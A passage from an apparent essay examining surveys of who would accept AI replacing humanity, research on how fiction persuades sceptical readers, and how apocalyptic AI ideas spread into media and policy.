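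Invitations went to researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, and only 6.2% of those who received one took part. Many of the invited researchers may have had nothing to do with the most advanced AI. Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate survey of the people who build it.

All these answers may also be out of date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced he was resigning. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the chance of human extinction, and that some put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Someone asked about extinction in 2022 may have thought first of nuclear war, but might now think of AI and answer differently.

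Even a survey question that mentions AI can leave unclear what would happen to humanity, so two people who both expect AI to "destroy humanity" may have completely different events in mind. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, for example, argues that AI could bring humanity down without killer robots, by flooding people with convincing falsehoods. In that future, people ruin their own societies and machines don't take over.

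### The figure of 5% to 10% of AI developers

People online sometimes repeat the claim that 5% to 10% of AI developers would accept being replaced by AI. The figure has come up in discussion of Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?*, but the essay doesn't contain it.

The nearest thing to a basis for the popular figure is an estimate by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) reports that he has met a surprising number of people who seem "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He thinks more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and "maybe as high as 10%". His estimate comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. The popular figure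 may have a different origin, since its lower end is higher than Critch's.

Critch's conversations are good evidence that such people exist, and they fit what Samuel heard in New York, but they don't reliably show how many there are. He didn't choose his colleagues at random or ask them all the same question. People may have raised the subject with him because they knew it interested him, and he is more likely to remember those who wanted humanity replaced than those who talked about other things. Sun told Qureshi she had the impression that such views are uncommon in AI companies.

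His definition is also broad. He lists six attitudes that can lead people to accept extinction. Some involve sympathy for machine successors, such as seeing AIs as humanity's children or loving an AI companion more than other people. Others are selfishness and short-sightedness, which he compares to the attitudes of tobacco companies and oil executives. A developer who thinks only about the next product launch could therefore count towards the 10% without wanting machines to replace anyone.

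Critch thinks there is about a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand the economy to machines after they match human abilities, and that industries serving people will shrink until nobody is left. He expects this because between 1% and 10% of humans will knowingly tolerate it. He co-founded a healthcare company partly to keep one of those industries going. He therefore had reason to notice evidence for his estimate, though that doesn't make it dishonest.

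If the highest figure is right, 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction. In Coleman's American samples, almost 7% of people called extinction good and about another quarter called it neither good nor bad, so developers would be no more accepting of it than the general public, and perhaps less. The comparison is rough, since Critch was judging private conversations and Coleman's participants were answering a multiple-choice question. Still, 10% sounds alarming mainly because people assume that the share among the general public is close to zero. The more important difference between the two groups is that developers may be able to act on their views.

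This figure is easy to confuse with another 5% that often appears in discussions of AI. In 2022, the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely various outcomes of advanced AI were, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to the extremely bad ones. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* notes that nearly half of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and warns against reading the 5% as the share who expect disaster. The survey asked only for forecasts, so the 5% is also not the share who would accept disaster.

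A lack of worry is also weak evidence of acceptance. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on answers from nearly 4,000 researchers. Most were concerned about everyday problems with how people use AI, not about an apocalypse. Some might not mind if machines took over, but a simpler explanation is that most thought a takeover unlikely or had more immediate worries.

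### Expecting a future and liking it

A person can find a future plausible or not, and attractive or not, which gives four positions. Sutton expects machines to succeed humanity and says we should be glad about it. Critch puts the chance that humanity will not survive AI at about 85%, but he is trying to prevent that outcome. An engineer might hope for mind uploading while being sure it will never work. Her neighbour might find uploading both impossible and revolting.

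Polling people only on whether AI will destroy humanity puts Sutton and Critch in the same group, although Sutton would welcome machine successors and Critch is working to stop them. The size of that group doesn't show how many people in it would be pleased. Polling people only on whether they like the idea of uploading has the opposite problem, because it doesn't distinguish the engineer from someone who has already made plans to be uploaded.

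The British survey asked about both likelihood and excitement. Living forever with the help of AI excited 25% of respondents and seemed likely to 19%. These totals limit how many people could have given each pair of answers, but they don't give the exact numbers.

| Living forever with the help of AI | Excited | Not excited |
|---|---|---|
| Thought it likely | 0% to 19% | 0% to 19% |
| Did not think it likely | 6% to 25% | 56% to 75% |

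Living forever excited 25% of respondents, but only 19% thought it likely, so at least 6% were excited without thinking it likely. They may not all have been firm doubters, because only 28% of respondents called it unlikely and many others were undecided. The 6% is also small enough that careless answers could account for some of it. Still, it is a direct sign that people outside the world of AI enthusiasts can be attracted to a prospect without believing in it.

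Living forever is a personal benefit, however, and people may feel differently about a future that has no place for them. Only 8% were excited about machines replacing the need for humans, so believers and doubters who liked that idea together made up at most 8% of the sample.

Coleman and colleagues asked the same people how likely extinction was and whether it would be good. Anyone could use their published data to sort the participants into the four positions, but the two groups attracted to extinction would together contain only 12, 13 or 17 people, depending on the sample. That is too few to compare believers with doubters. The Helsinki studies didn't measure belief in uploading, and Billet's questionnaire had no questions about machines taking over, so neither allows that comparison.

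A better survey would describe one future in detail, such as one in which conscious machines gradually take humanity's place and nobody dies early. Participants would rate how likely it was, then how good it would be. They could also say whether they would be sorry to learn that it was impossible. Doubters who said yes would be attracted to a future they didn't expect, which polls about likelihood don't measure. Half the participants could read a version in which the machines felt nothing, to test whether machine consciousness mattered to people.

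One of Coleman's experiments hints that the two judgements might be largely independent. The researchers gave some of 568 Americans a short course in expected value, the chance of an event multiplied by how much good or harm it would do. Those who took the course typically put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, compared with 12% for the rest. Yet both groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority over healthcare, education and other current problems. The experiment measured priorities, and hopes may work differently. If they work the same way, someone could stop believing in mind uploading and still want it just as much.

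## How stories influence people who do not believe them

Stories about machine futures might change what doubters think or feel. Psychologists have studied a closely related question by giving people stories, telling some of them that the stories are invented, and then asking about the real world. They call any change a story causes in a person's beliefs or attitudes "narrative persuasion", even when the person knows the story is fiction.

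### Readers who stop arguing

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) traced stories' influence on readers' beliefs to absorption, which they call transportation because a reader seems to travel into the story and come back slightly different. An absorbed reader's attention, feelings and mental pictures are all on the events. She has little attention left for objections and doesn't want to spoil the story by raising them. The events may come to feel like something she has lived through, and she may start to care what the characters think. Green and Brock also drew on psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people accept what they read by default and that disbelieving it takes extra effort.

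In the first of four experiments, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Students who were more absorbed in the story thought such stabbings were more common and were somewhat more in favour of supervising psychiatric patients, although the story never states either opinion.

In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled an average of about 4 passages, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. This fits the idea that absorbed readers stop arguing, but it could also be that readers who keep noticing things that seem false find it hard to stay absorbed.

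To find out whether absorption in a story led to agreement with it or the reverse, Green and Brock had to change how absorbed people were. They asked some students to look for words too difficult for a nine- or ten-year-old while reading a murder story, but the story was so gripping that several forgot to look. In the fourth experiment they used a milder story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an ice floe and refuse to kill each other. The students then rated their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship.

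| Group | Absorption (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's values (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the story normally | 63.81 | 4.86 |
| Hunted for difficult words | 58.97 | 4.65 |
| Did not read the story | not measured | 4.50 |

Taken together, the two groups of readers agreed with the story's values more than people who had not read it, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The readers who hunted for words were less absorbed and less persuaded, as the theory predicts. They also remembered slightly less of the plot, and when the researchers controlled for this, the difference in beliefs was statistically significant with one measure of memory but not with the other.

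*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) revises the earlier view that absorbed readers forget the real world. In one study it reviews, the most absorbed people also thought more about themselves and about real life. A story can bring back memories that agree with it, which strengthens its message. But a reader whose own experience contradicts the story may become critical and stop being absorbed. An engineer who works with language models every day may therefore resist a film about one more easily than someone who doesn't. She has no such experience to set against a story about mind uploading, because nobody has been uploaded.

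### Invented or impossible

Green and Brock told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. None of these labels made a consistent difference to what the students believed afterwards. But in each of these three experiments, about a third of the students could not say correctly whether the story was true, so many of them may have missed the label. In the fourth experiment, students had to state whether the story was fact or fiction before they read it, and only 11 of 165 got it wrong later. The label still made no detectable difference to their beliefs.

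Ruth, who enjoys *Colossus* while being certain that no machine could take over, is in a slightly different situation. A student who knows that the boy and his dog never existed can still believe in loyalty. The student doubts that the events happened, whereas Ruth also doubts that they could happen.

Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007) came closer to Ruth's case by using claims that contradict common knowledge. At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank by his family and friends. The characters make 16 claims about the world. Each reader saw eight in a true version and eight in a false one, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. For comparison, another 23 people read a different story. Half of the participants gave their opinions immediately and half two weeks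 later.

| What the characters had said | Change in agreement with the truth, immediately | Change after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The true version | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| The false version | −0.34 | −0.61 |

The changes are in points on a nine-point scale, relative to people who read the other story. Only the decreases were statistically significant. A decrease of 0.61 points is small, but it is surprising that the effect was larger after two weeks, when one might expect readers to have forgotten the story.

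Appel and Richter explain this as a sleeper effect. People discount a claim while they remember that it came from a novel, but they forget the source faster than the claim. A year after finishing *Colossus*, Ruth might take it for granted that a very intelligent computer would hide its abilities, without remembering where she got the idea. But Appel and Richter didn't test whether their readers had forgotten the source. They also surveyed different people at the two times, with only 29 readers in each group, so chance may account for some of the growth.

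### How large the effects are

Larger reviews find that stories persuade people, but usually not by much. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, combined 37 studies of beliefs and 40 of attitudes. Exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with it and 0.19 with attitudes that did, which accounts for roughly 3% and 4% of the variation. They found mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, reports a correlation of only 0.063. In that analysis, audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not, so a film about a machine takeover might persuade more people than a novel about one.

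*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies to test whether stories keep their influence. Each study compared a single story with a message that was not a story, such as a leaflet, and tested people both immediately and after a delay of one day to six months, about two months on average. The table shows how much more the stories persuaded people than the other messages did, in standard deviations.

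| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 |
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Stories kept their small advantage over the leaflets, but it did not grow significantly, as the sleeper effect suggests it should. These figures only compare the two, so both may have lost influence at the same rate. For fictional stories alone, the later advantage was 0.08, and the range of plausible values just included zero. All but two of the 14 studies were about health, a very different subject from the end of humanity.

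Chance could easily explain the differences for beliefs but probably not those for attitudes. If the same is true of stories about machine futures, a novel might change how people feel about being replaced more than whether they expect it. It would then be natural for readers to be attracted to the idea without believing it. But the estimate for beliefs is imprecise, and Braddock and Dillard did find an effect on beliefs.

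Most of these experiments used a single story, whereas a science fiction fan may read hundreds. Many small effects in the same direction could add up to a large one, though they may cancel out for a fan who reads about both utopias and massacres. Fans also choose what they read, so their greater approval of uploading in the Helsinki studies may have come before the reading.

Green and Brock recorded 50 students' opinions five to nine weeks before the students read the murder story. Those opinions did not predict how absorbed the students became. But the researchers chose the story, and people at home can avoid films about uploading.

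### What a reader might learn from Colossus

A story can influence Ruth without making her welcome the machines. Readers absorbed in "Murder at the Mall" became more worried about violence, and *Colossus* should likewise make her more wary of giving computers control of weapons. Frightening stories about AI may therefore make people resist it.

But Appel and Richter's false facts had little to do with the moral of their story. Characters mentioned them in passing while readers were wondering what would happen to the kidnapped student. Novels about machines also contain background assumptions, such as the idea that a sufficiently complex computer will want things, or that a copied mind is the same person. Ruth could reject the future Jones describes and still absorb some of these assumptions. The same book might make her more hostile to machine rule but also more willing to believe it could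 happen.

Some research on human futures has used short texts, but it bears only indirectly on whether stories influence people who do not believe them. Everyone in the Helsinki studies read some version of Henry's story, so we cannot tell from the results whether reading it changed anyone's mind about uploading. Schubert, Caviola and Faber did compare different texts, and the promise of a utopia for survivors made many more participants find extinction uniquely bad. Participants had no particular reason to believe in this utopia, but the question asked them to suppose it, and they may have forgotten about it soon afterwards.

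Researchers could test this directly by giving some people who doubt uploading a story in which it works, and giving other doubters an unrelated story. Two weeks later, both groups would say how likely they thought uploading was and how much they would like it. If the uploading story raised only the second answer, it would have made uploading more attractive to doubters without making them believe in it.

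### Novelists and journalists who spread the idea

In his 2010 article, Geraci argued that the quasi-religious futures he calls Apocalyptic AI became familiar partly through people who did not endorse them. Moravec first published his ideas about uploading in 1978, in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Three decades later, they were appearing in newspapers, engineering journals and government reports.

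Novelists had reason to depart from Moravec's account of these futures, because a plot needs something to go wrong. Moravec expected that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would stop making it. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), selfish machines use uploaded human minds as money. Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003) makes uploading central to a murder mystery at a Disney theme park. Neither book promotes uploading, but to follow the plot, readers have to accept that it works. Geraci thinks this makes the idea familiar and comfortable. Robert Ettinger, an early transhumanist, had hoped for this kind of help, writing that poets and novelists might "pave the way for superman".

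Sceptical journalists also gave the ideas publicity. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in February 2009. The writer did not share his views and quoted several people who opposed them, but Kurzweil could still explain himself to a large audience, and the *Chicago Tribune* soon quoted the article. *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine with more than 385,000 readers in engineering, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Most of its contributors thought the singularity was a long way off or impossible, and only two essays argued for it. Geraci considers the report significant anyway, because the editors treated the subject as worth engineers' time.

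In Britain, a report for the government's Office of Science and Technology discussed intelligent machines as an unlikely possibility. Some scientists dismissed the report as uninformed. They then held a public discussion of it in April 2007, which presumably made it known to people who would never have read it.

Believers played a larger part inside American institutions. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, co-edited the proceedings of government-sponsored conferences on enhancing human abilities. He also helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible. Kurzweil testified to Congress in favour of a law on nanotechnology research, and the version that passed in 2003 mentioned concerns about machines more intelligent than people. In 2007 a congressional committee's report on nanotechnology discussed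 the singularity. Kurzweil then co-founded Singularity University on a NASA campus in California, with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

This is good evidence that the ideas became widely known, but much weaker evidence of what they changed. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but Congress could have had ordinary economic reasons. Applicants to Singularity University may have wanted business contacts. Even at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many of the people Geraci met had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before his visit, and he concedes that such beliefs have no bearing on the details of robotics research.

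### Midgley on beliefs nobody admits to

Midgley wrote in 1992 about physicists who imagined humanity filling the universe as computer programs. She anticipated the reply that nobody really believes such things, which she thought was "a bit naive about the way belief works". Reviewers may sneer at the ideas, but science journalists pass them on, novelists use them and readers remember them. This spreads a world-picture, a general sense of what people are and where history is going, which she thought could shape people's thinking even if they rejected the details.

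She worried about two parts of this picture, the belief that progress is inevitable and the conviction that people are really the same as computer programs. Someone might laugh at the idea that their descendants will hibernate in clouds of cosmic dust but still assume that their mind is software. That person has already accepted the premise that makes uploading seem reasonable, and doubts only whether it can be engineered.

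Midgley gives no evidence that readers pick up these beliefs from speculative physics. Appel and Richter's experiment makes her account more plausible, since their readers also absorbed passing claims from a story they knew was invented. But claims about exercise are much simpler than a view of human nature. People can also come to think of the mind as a program by studying psychology or philosophy. Many serious thinkers in those fields have defended versions of that view, so Midgley is too quick to call it a groundless superstition.

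Her point about inevitability is easier to apply. Sutton's case for welcoming machine successors begins with four arguments that nobody can stop them. A listener who doubts his timetable may still feel that resistance is pointless, and so do nothing to prevent a future they dislike.

### Apocalyptic language in AI policy

People who want to stop machines from replacing humanity often describe the same future as people who welcome it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Moravec had described much the same prospect with pride, but the letter asked whether people *should* take this risk, which implies that they can still refuse.

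Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace how warnings about AI reached governments. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center also helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it. In these cases, frightening pictures of the future accompanied attempts to restrain AI.

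Bareis and colleagues think this language does harm. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that it could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They found many dramatic phrases, such as "going rogue" and "gaining the upper hand", as well as precise-looking numbers, including a claim that one approach could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. In their view, such figures make speculation look like measurement, and talk of a sudden breakthrough makes people feel they have little time to act. Politicians have limited attention, so they may neglect present problems such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

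Almost none of the 81 papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues reasonably ask for forecasts that take these into account. But they chose the papers in September 2024, and they rely partly on an argument that progress in computing is running into physical limits. AI's rapid improvement since then has weakened that argument. They also say the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of warnings about that risk.

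Their review also does not show that apocalyptic language caused any of these policies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had also been warning about its dangers, and officials may have listened because of their expertise. Von der Leyen may have quoted the word "extinction" because it was dramatic, because she thought the danger was real, or both. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing officials the same evidence in plain and in dramatic language and comparing which measures they support.
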